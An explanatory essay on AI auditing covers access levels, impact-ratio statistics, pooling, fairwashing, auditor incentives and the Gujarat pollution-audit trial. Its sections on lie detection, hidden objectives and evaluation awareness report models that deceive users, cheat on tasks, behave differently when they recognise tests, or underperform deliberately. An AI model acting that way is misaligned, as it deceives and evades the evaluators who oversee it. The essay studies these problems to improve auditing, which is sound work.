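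Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour wider access but acknowledge several risks. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its architecture. An evaluator given a version without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack. Someone who evaluates models for several companies might unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another.

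Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They suspect that companies also resist deeper access because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management and make them liable.

Charnock and colleagues seek a compromise by matching access to how much a release advances the model's abilities. For a minor update, black-box access and minimal information might be enough. A significant jump in ability would justify some view of the model's workings, and a step-change would justify white-box access and comprehensive information. They also count time as part of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Evaluators with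 so little time can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, so they would gain less from white-box access.

### What each kind of access can prove

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what an auditor can conclude from each piece of evidence a company might show her.

An auditor can find signs of a possible problem in the training data, for instance if a ranking tool was trained on the records of very few women. But two teams can train quite different tools on the same data, so the auditor cannot deduce how a particular tool behaves from the data alone.

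An auditor can discover a bad decision by reading the training procedure. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked Facebook to justify it, though she could not have predicted exactly what people would see.

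A company can also reveal a model's structure without revealing its parameters. When Twitter, now X, did this for its recommendation system, readers learned that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. This kind of access is perhaps the easiest to interpret, but two models with the same structure can behave very differently.

Only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will use. Cen and Alur therefore consider black-box access to the model the minimum for any meaningful audit, and compare this access to permission to crash-test a car. Their view is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary without being enough. Cen and Alur accept that a black-box audit cannot reveal the developers' intent, which matters in much of American law.

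To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Let *f* be the system and *g(f)* the amount by which it misses the criterion, so that the system complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. For the four-fifths rule, *g(f)* would be 0.8 minus the impact ratio. A ratio of 0.67 gives 0.13, so the ranking tool fails. But the auditor sees only a sample of the tool's decisions, so she has to start with a presumption and ask whether her evidence is strong enough to overturn it.

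If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the vendor benefits from giving her very little data. Suppose it hands over the records of 20 men and 20 women, and the tool selected six of the men and four of the women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but a tool that selected 30% of men and had a true ratio of 0.8 would produce a ratio this low about 40% of the time, so she could not reject the presumption. With the 1,000 men and 800 women of the original example, such a tool would produce a ratio of 0.67 or less under 2% of the time, so she could reject it.

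If the auditor instead presumes that the tool breaks the rule until the evidence shows otherwise, the vendor has a reason to give her everything. New York City's law requires enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur point out that it does not specify which presumption the auditor should start from. The omission is serious because a significant result can reject a presumption but not confirm it. An auditor who presumed compliance could collect data on a perfectly fair tool forever without reaching significance.

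The law also limits what an auditor can ask for. Cen and Alur's slides on the same work, *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, quote the EU's AI Act, which obliges regulators and outside assessors to protect trade secrets, including source code. That duty restricts what they may reveal, not what they may see. California's privacy law goes further and states that its rules on risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

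One of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box audits is too optimistic. They write that human recruiters can hide their prejudices from an investigator, whereas the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the answers come from that system and respond to the questions the auditor asked.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

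In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho treat access as one of three resources. The others are the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power she can use to analyse the answers.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a small neural network called a probe. They trained each probe on cases with known answers, using only a set amount of each resource, and then scored it on new cases. The probe's parameter count represented computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind that output, then the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times.

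A level curve joins the combinations of access and queries that have equal scores, like a contour line on a map. If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", the auditor can do equally well with either. A company that wants to keep its model's workings secret could then offer her more queries instead of deeper access. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access would not improve the audit.

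Goyal, Cen and Ho tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

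In the fairness task, each classifier made yes-or-no predictions about people from two groups, and the probe had to estimate the difference between the groups' average predictions. Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, except with the smaller probes. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

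Queries matter here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor only has to collect enough outputs to estimate it. Computing power probably matters because the probes had to learn the task from examples. A real auditor could subtract one average from the other with very little computing power. An auditor who only wants to know the ranking tool's impact ratio should therefore ask for more applications before she asks for the tool's parameters.

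In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's real response to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the classifier gave it the opposite answer with similar confidence. A vendor might do the same by answering an auditor's query about a woman's application with the tool's response to someone else's application.

The measure of success was the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

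Access was decisive because "yes" is a plausible answer to either input. The early layers probably still carry traces of the input the classifier actually processed, so the probe can detect a mismatch with the query. Even so, these average gains raise the score only to about 0.7, which is far from reliable. The simulated developer also passed on genuine activations from the other input, whereas a more determined developer might forge the activations too. Goyal, Cen and Ho expect many consistent layers to be harder to fake than one answer, but they did not test this.

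The lie task used existing transcripts from versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Giving the probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised its score by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. These scores are similar, so one hidden layer substituted for roughly 2,900 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98, which it could not do with transcripts alone. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

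The results behind these averages vary widely between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

The researchers then tried the same probes on unfamiliar lies. In one kind, a user who had stated a harmful purpose asked a question, and the model denied knowing the answer. In another, the model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

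More access sometimes made the probes worse at detecting lies. When the lie was to choose a different answer from the one the model gave under neutral conditions, the probes did best with the reply and a summary of its word probabilities, and slightly worse when also given the hidden layers. With hidden layers and 3,000 training transcripts, they did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. Plausibly, the probes learned to rely on details in the hidden layers that were peculiar to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. The summary had only eight numbers, which gave the probes less to overfit. More training transcripts made the problem worse on average. An auditor looking for lies of an unknown kind would need varied examples of lying as well as access.

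There are good reasons not to turn these figures into rules. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny networks that took five numbers as input and were trained on synthetic data. The language models were larger, but all were open models, and the transcripts came from a benchmark. The level curves show the best of the 64 runs, so a typical probe would do worse, though a better auditing method might do better with the same resources. Drawing the curves also requires full access and the right answers, so an auditor could not draw them when auditing a closed model.

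The experiment also tested only part of what Casper and colleagues recommend. It used probes on the models' activations, but did not include fine-tuning the models, using their gradients or examining their training data. So the fact that the later hidden layers helped little in the lie task is not evidence against those methods.

A 2025 "auditing game" suggests that deeper access can matter a great deal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report that a team with the model's parameters and training data uncovered the objective, but the team that could only query the model through an API did not. The result does not show whether the parameters, the training data or both mattered, or whether the API team would have succeeded with more queries or more computing power.

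### Access without disclosure

If an auditor needs deep access, a company can give it to her without letting her take the model away. The simplest way is to bring her to its offices. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. An auditor of a frontier developer could work in a secure room, under a confidentiality agreement, and use any white-box method she liked.

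An auditor working on site would still need a way to check that the model she tests is the one customers use and that the company has shown her all the relevant records. The company can also restrict an on-site review, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and could not query the main model involved. The public would have to trust the auditor, because nobody else could repeat her tests.

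A structured interface lets the auditor work remotely. She sends a program, the company runs it on the model, and she receives only the results. In one version, she first develops her tests on a mock model and mock data that she can see in full. Casper and colleagues call the access "de facto white-box" if her program can do anything except copy the parameters. Such an interface is hard to design because she could reconstruct the parameters from some innocent-looking results. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a company objects to a request. In the manipulation task, however, the auditor still cannot tell from a result alone whether the company ran her program on the right model and input.

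The auditor also has secrets to protect. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argue that people have particularly overlooked the evaluator's need for privacy. A company that sees the test questions could train its next model to answer them, which would make the test useless.

A secure enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer chip, can run a test without showing the auditor's questions to the company or the company's model to the auditor. It can also issue a signed record of the code it ran. In OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) and staff from Anthropic tried the method with a set of biology questions, using an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own.

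Google's double-blind test of a small Gemini model in 2026 went further because the model was proprietary. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the questions were also unpublished and came from the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. NIST has begun collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software, PySyft.

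*Attestable Audits* (2025), another proposal for audits inside such hardware, acknowledges that these audits still depend on the hardware's suppliers. A flaw in the chip could expose the model or make the signed record worthless. The record also cannot show that the audit's questions were good.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust either the hardware or an auditor. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a system called ZKAudit that works like this:

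1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its training data and another to the model's parameters. A commitment is like a fingerprint, because it reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to them.
2. The company publishes a proof that training on that data produced those parameters.
3. Someone asks a question about the data or the model, such as whether the training data included a particular copyrighted work.
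4. The company works out the answer privately and publishes it, with a proof that it used the data and parameters it had committed to.

An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Anyone could check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but the company would need between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes to prove a training step on a single image, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

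ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which a company may consider a trade secret, and it doesn't protect against tampered training data. Its proofs, like any others, guarantee only the specific claim being proved. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can have a valid proof of over 99% accuracy on test data the developer already knew, yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They propose using test data independent of both the model and its training data. For a ranking tool, the auditor would have to choose applications the vendor had not seen and keep them secret until the vendor had committed to its model.

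## What audit tests can and cannot show

An auditor has to draw her conclusion from a limited number of cases, however much access she has, and a margin of error shows how far she can rely on that conclusion.

### The margin of error in an impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women go through a hiring screen, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women pass. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. But another 400 applicants of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to estimate the margin of error is to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio. If *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men pass, the 95% interval for the logarithm is:

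ln(impact ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of the ratio is −0.288 ± 0.271, which converts to a range of about 0.57 to 0.98 for the ratio itself. If an auditor calculated such intervals for many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

The top of the interval is just below 1, so she has reasonable evidence that the screen passes women at a lower rate than men. But much of the interval is above 0.8, so she does not have good evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8. If the observed ratio stayed at 0.75, she would need about 3,500 men and 3,500 women to bring the top of the interval down to 0.8.

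If only 50 men and 50 women apply, and 20 of the men and 15 of the women pass, the ratio is still 0.75, but the interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.29. The audit cannot rule out either equal pass rates or a screen that passes women at less than half the rate of men. The auditor has learned very little, but the vendor could truthfully announce that she found "no statistically significant disparity".

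An auditor who applied the four-fifths threshold mechanically to groups of 50 would often be wrong. A screen that treated men and women identically would fail by chance about 40% of the time, and one with a true selection-rate ratio of 0.75 would pass about 40% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates both kinds of error for a range of selection rates and concludes that the rule will miss many cases of discrimination and flag a substantial fraction of fair practices.

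The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), allows for this. A ratio below 0.8 might not count against an employer if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". For example, if 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women passed, the ratio would be 0.90, with an interval from about 0.87 to 0.93. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate.

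These intervals concern how the screen would treat further applicants. An auditor who has the records of everyone who applied last year knows that 40% of the men and 30% of the women passed. The employer can still argue that this gap arose by chance.

The threshold may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the commission expected the change to take effect in January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring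 Tests* (2026) cautions that the opinion does not permit employers to stop monitoring their selection tools. An auditor could still calculate the ratio and its interval without the rule but would need another source for the threshold.

### What pooling can hide

The obvious remedy for a small sample is to combine it with others, and New York City's hiring law permits audits that use several employers' data in some circumstances. Pooling can make a disparity disappear. Suppose two employers use the same screen:

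| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse at both employers, yet the combined figures show equal pass rates. This happens because Employer A passes a far larger share of its applicants, and half of the women applied there but only a quarter of the men. The auditor can get the benefit of the larger sample without hiding the disparity by averaging the two employers' ratios instead of adding up their applicants. If she gives more weight to the more precise ratio, the average is 0.75, with an interval from about 0.62 to 0.91.

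Pooling groups of people can also hide a disparity. Suppose a screen passes 80 of 200 white applicants, 60 of 120 Asian applicants and 20 of 80 Black applicants. An auditor who combined the Asian and Black applicants as "minority applicants" would find that 80 of 200 passed, the same rate as for white applicants. Separately, the rates are 50% for Asian applicants and 25% for Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants, measured against the group with the highest rate, is 0.5.

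Dividing applicants more finely, though, makes each group smaller, and an auditor who compares the lowest of ten selection rates with the highest will usually find a gap even if the screen is fair. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates, for up to ten groups, how many applicants each group needs before the auditor should expect a fair practice to meet the threshold. The auditor can best guard against misleading gaps by choosing her groups before she sees the results and reporting the results for every group.

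### Measuring the wrong thing

An auditor can also measure a ratio precisely and still miss the harm. Suppose 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women pass the screen, but the screen also ranks those who pass, and recruiters interview only the top 20. If 16 of those are men, the women's impact ratio is 1 at the stage the auditor examined and 0.25 at the stage that decides who gets an interview. A selection rate also excludes people who gave up before they finished applying. Under the federal rule, a smaller gap may count against an employer whose conduct has discouraged one group from applying.

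Researchers call a test valid if it measures what its users think it measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to protect "ecological validity" as well, meaning that test conditions should resemble conditions of use.

Both are harder to achieve for a general-purpose model. The non-profit evaluator METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Most of the early tasks had answers that a computer could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says the central question is how far progress on such tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. METR's update of November 2026 included some of this harder-to-measure work. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none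 of the designs useful, though an auditor who had seen only the coding scores could easily have expected better.

She could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model because her test was too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Many safety claims are about what a model cannot do, so a test that cannot establish an upper limit leaves out the most important part of the evidence for them.

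Having few hard tasks also makes estimates less precise. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

A score may also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting flaws in the test or breaking the rules of the task. METR detected more cheating in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how it detected and handled these attempts. Two evaluators can report quite different abilities from the same evidence if one counts such a task as a success and the other as a failure, so an audit report should state which rule the evaluator used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant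 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, say that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Showing the auditor a cleaner system

A valid test can give misleading results if the auditee makes the system behave differently during it. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the standard laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory test measured the right pollutant accurately, but its results did not reflect emissions in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

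The vendor of a hiring screen could mislead an auditor who relied on its records by deleting some of them, without any special software. In the first example, 60 of 200 women passed. If the vendor deleted the records of 50 women who failed, the remaining records would all be genuine, but they would show 60 passes among 150 women, a rate of 40%, and an impact ratio of 1.

Computer scientists call this sort of deception "fairwashing". Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used the word in 2019 for a company's practice of explaining an unfair model's decisions with a simpler, fairer-looking set of rules. The rules seem to be a faithful summary because they match most of the model's decisions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* uses the term more broadly, for any strategic manipulation of audit evidence. In its experiment on detecting manipulated answers, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no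 outputs could do no better than guess.

The auditor's best defence is to get evidence from sources the auditee doesn't control. She could ask the employers how many people applied and compare the total with the vendor's records, which would expose the missing women. She could also send test applications through the public website and check whether their scores match those the vendor gives her for the same applications. This is like testing the car on the road, and an outsider can do it without the vendor's permission. Neither check helps much with a model that hasn't been deployed, because both rely on the system being in use.

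### Models that recognise tests

People at Volkswagen wrote software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and documented it in a range of models in 2025 and 2026.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models it studied could distinguish tests from real use well above chance. Given one conversation of each kind, the weakest model would identify the test about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%. Each company's newest tested model did better than its older ones, and the companies have since released newer models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it, and an auditor who reads only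 its answers would not know.

It is less clear how often models act on their recognition that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high score on *EvalDetectBench* does not prove that a model misleads its auditors.

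*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one task when told that the task was a test, whereas its predecessor's behavior hardly changed. The author calls this work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative". If the result holds up, auditors cannot assume that being told about a test will affect a new model as little as it affected the last one.

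Anthropic has looked for the same problem from inside its models. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that recognising a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that recognising a test affected the model's choices cannot tell whether the audit made it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

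Test results could be too favourable or too unfavourable. Li and colleagues explain that a model might behave well because it recognises a safety test, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every favourable result.

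In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Financial auditors issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, and AI auditors need the same option. A law that makes deployment depend on an audit would then have to specify whether a developer may release a model when the auditor has reached no conclusion. If release is allowed, a model whose behavior made the audit inconclusive would be treated the same as one that passed.

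More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but models are also getting better at recognising them. Auditors can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use, if the developer provides the records and protects its customers' privacy. With white-box access, they can also check the model's internals for signs that it has recognised a test without saying so. Auditors cannot yet use either method to establish that a model would behave the same way if it were certain it was not being observed.

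### When findings expire

A finding can go out of date even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. Suppose a screen for warehouse jobs passes 50% of applicants who have a forklift certificate and 20% of those who don't, regardless of sex. During the audit, half of the men and half of the women have the certificate, so 35% of each group pass and the impact ratio is 1. The employer then advertises more widely. Among the new applicants, 60% of the men but only 20% of the women have the certificate. Now 38% of the men and 26% of the women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.68.

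*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each finding include validity conditions, the assumptions that must hold for the finding to remain reliable. For the warehouse screen, these might include the model version, the wording of the prompt, the passing score and the proportions of men and women with a certificate. If any condition no longer holds, the finding should lapse automatically. This is better than an expiry date alone, since a finding may become wrong before that date or remain sound after it if the system hasn't changed.

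An incident can prompt a new review of a system that was not involved in it. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This was the company's assessment of its own models, not an audit, but an auditor who had relied on the earlier rating would have had the same reason to reassess the risk.

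*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that periodic audits cannot keep up with AI agents, which can start new copies of themselves and use tools in unpredictable ways. Its framework borrows from cybersecurity, where companies have moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their defences. The framework divides a legal requirement into specific claims, links each claim to automated checks that pass or fail, and combines the results into a rating for the system and for the whole organisation. For the warehouse screen, a program could check every night that the prompt was unchanged and recalculate the impact ratio.

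Lupo and colleagues reviewed 13 existing frameworks and found that they depended too much on documents and lacked the necessary automation. Their own framework did well, but on a benchmark they had designed. They also mapped the Australian government's guidelines for AI to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. This shows that auditors can apply the method to a real product, but not that it catches more faults than an ordinary audit.

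Reducing every check to pass or fail also discards the margin of error. If a program tests for a gap between men and women every week at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair screen has about a 93% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. The auditor could demand stronger evidence before each alarm, but real problems would then go unnoticed for longer. An employer with ten applicants a week would need 40 weeks to collect the 400 applicants in the first example. Continuous monitoring works much better for facts that a computer can check immediately, such as whether somebody has changed the prompt.

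A monitor also checks only what someone has programmed it to check. The program that recalculates the impact ratio every night would not detect that recruiters had started to interview only the top 20 candidates. A vendor that supplies the data can delete records of rejected women from a nightly feed as easily as from an annual report. No automated check can establish whether engineers feel free to report a fault, or whether managers have ignored the last three alarms. Periodic assessments of governance therefore remain necessary, and they also let auditors check whether the monitor is still measuring the right things.

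## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

Assessing how a company is run requires judgement, and a contracted auditor is judging the company that chose her and pays her.

### How a fee can change a finding

Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool asks four honest firms for proposals, and each would count applicants differently. One would include people who gave up halfway through the form, and another would combine data from several employers. Their methods would produce impact ratios of 0.67, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.84. If the vendor can guess from the firms' earlier reports which one would produce the highest ratio, it will hire that firm, and the tool will clear the four-fifths threshold without anyone having lied. Raji and colleagues cite research showing similar behavior among car owners, who are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed their car.

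The vendor then negotiates the scope. It may submit its best product, or leave out the stage at which recruiters interview only the top 20 candidates. Pymetrics helped frame the questions in its own audit, which the auditors called a "cooperative audit". ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

Next, the auditor sends the vendor a draft, which is reasonable because the vendor may spot errors. But the vendor may also ask her to call a disparity "an area for improvement", or to move it from the summary to an appendix. Each change is small, and she may accept it to keep the discussion friendly.

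The auditor also hopes that the vendor will hire her again next year, and perhaps buy other services from her. One study that Raji and colleagues cite examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers and found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Another found that executive pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the client other services.

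The standard reply is that an auditor with many clients would lose more from a scandal than she could gain by pleasing one of them. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, explains that this holds only if outsiders can eventually recognise a bad audit and no single client provides too much of the auditor's income. The first condition is doubtful for AI, since a rejected applicant will rarely learn what an audit missed. Langenbucher adds that a new auditing firm has no reputation to lose and may rationally compete by being lenient. The large accounting firms have reputations, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

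### Enron and the reforms that followed

Arthur Andersen was one of the most respected accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, and many people believe that fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the failure.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also barred auditors from selling some kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave control of the auditor to a committee of the company's board instead of its managers. The lead partner on each audit now has to change periodically. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted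 companies to change the whole auditing firm, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Research suggests that the PCAOB's inspections improved audits, partly because weaker auditors left the market. But public companies still pay their auditors, so this experience provides evidence about supervision but little about what would happen if somebody else paid.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

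The rules already included several safeguards that reformers now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

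The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
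4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

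The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit when the back-checks found only 14% there. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their emissions. Duflo and colleagues presume that these plants expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports. Accurate reports put them at risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

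The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and if plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. The money in the central pool was also raised for the study, whereas a permanent scheme would probably have to collect it from the plants.

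### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But their main finding was that the same auditors became more truthful once the firms they audited no longer chose or paid them, and this does not seem to depend on anything specific to pollution. A regulator could randomly assign auditors to vendors of hiring tools and pay the auditors a flat fee, funded by a levy on the vendors.

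Back-checks would also work for an impact ratio. A second auditor could recalculate it from the employers' records, and the first would have to explain any difference. Back-checks would work less well for a judgement that a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate, because no later measurement will reveal the right answer. Two competent teams may disagree, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will say. Even inspectors with written rules can disagree. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although training and peer review made them more consistent.

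For software, a regulator could instead plant a known fault in a test system and see which auditors find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal but used back-checks because pollution already varies unpredictably. Planting a fault in a hiring tool would be cheap, and researchers have already tested auditing teams on a language model given a hidden objective.

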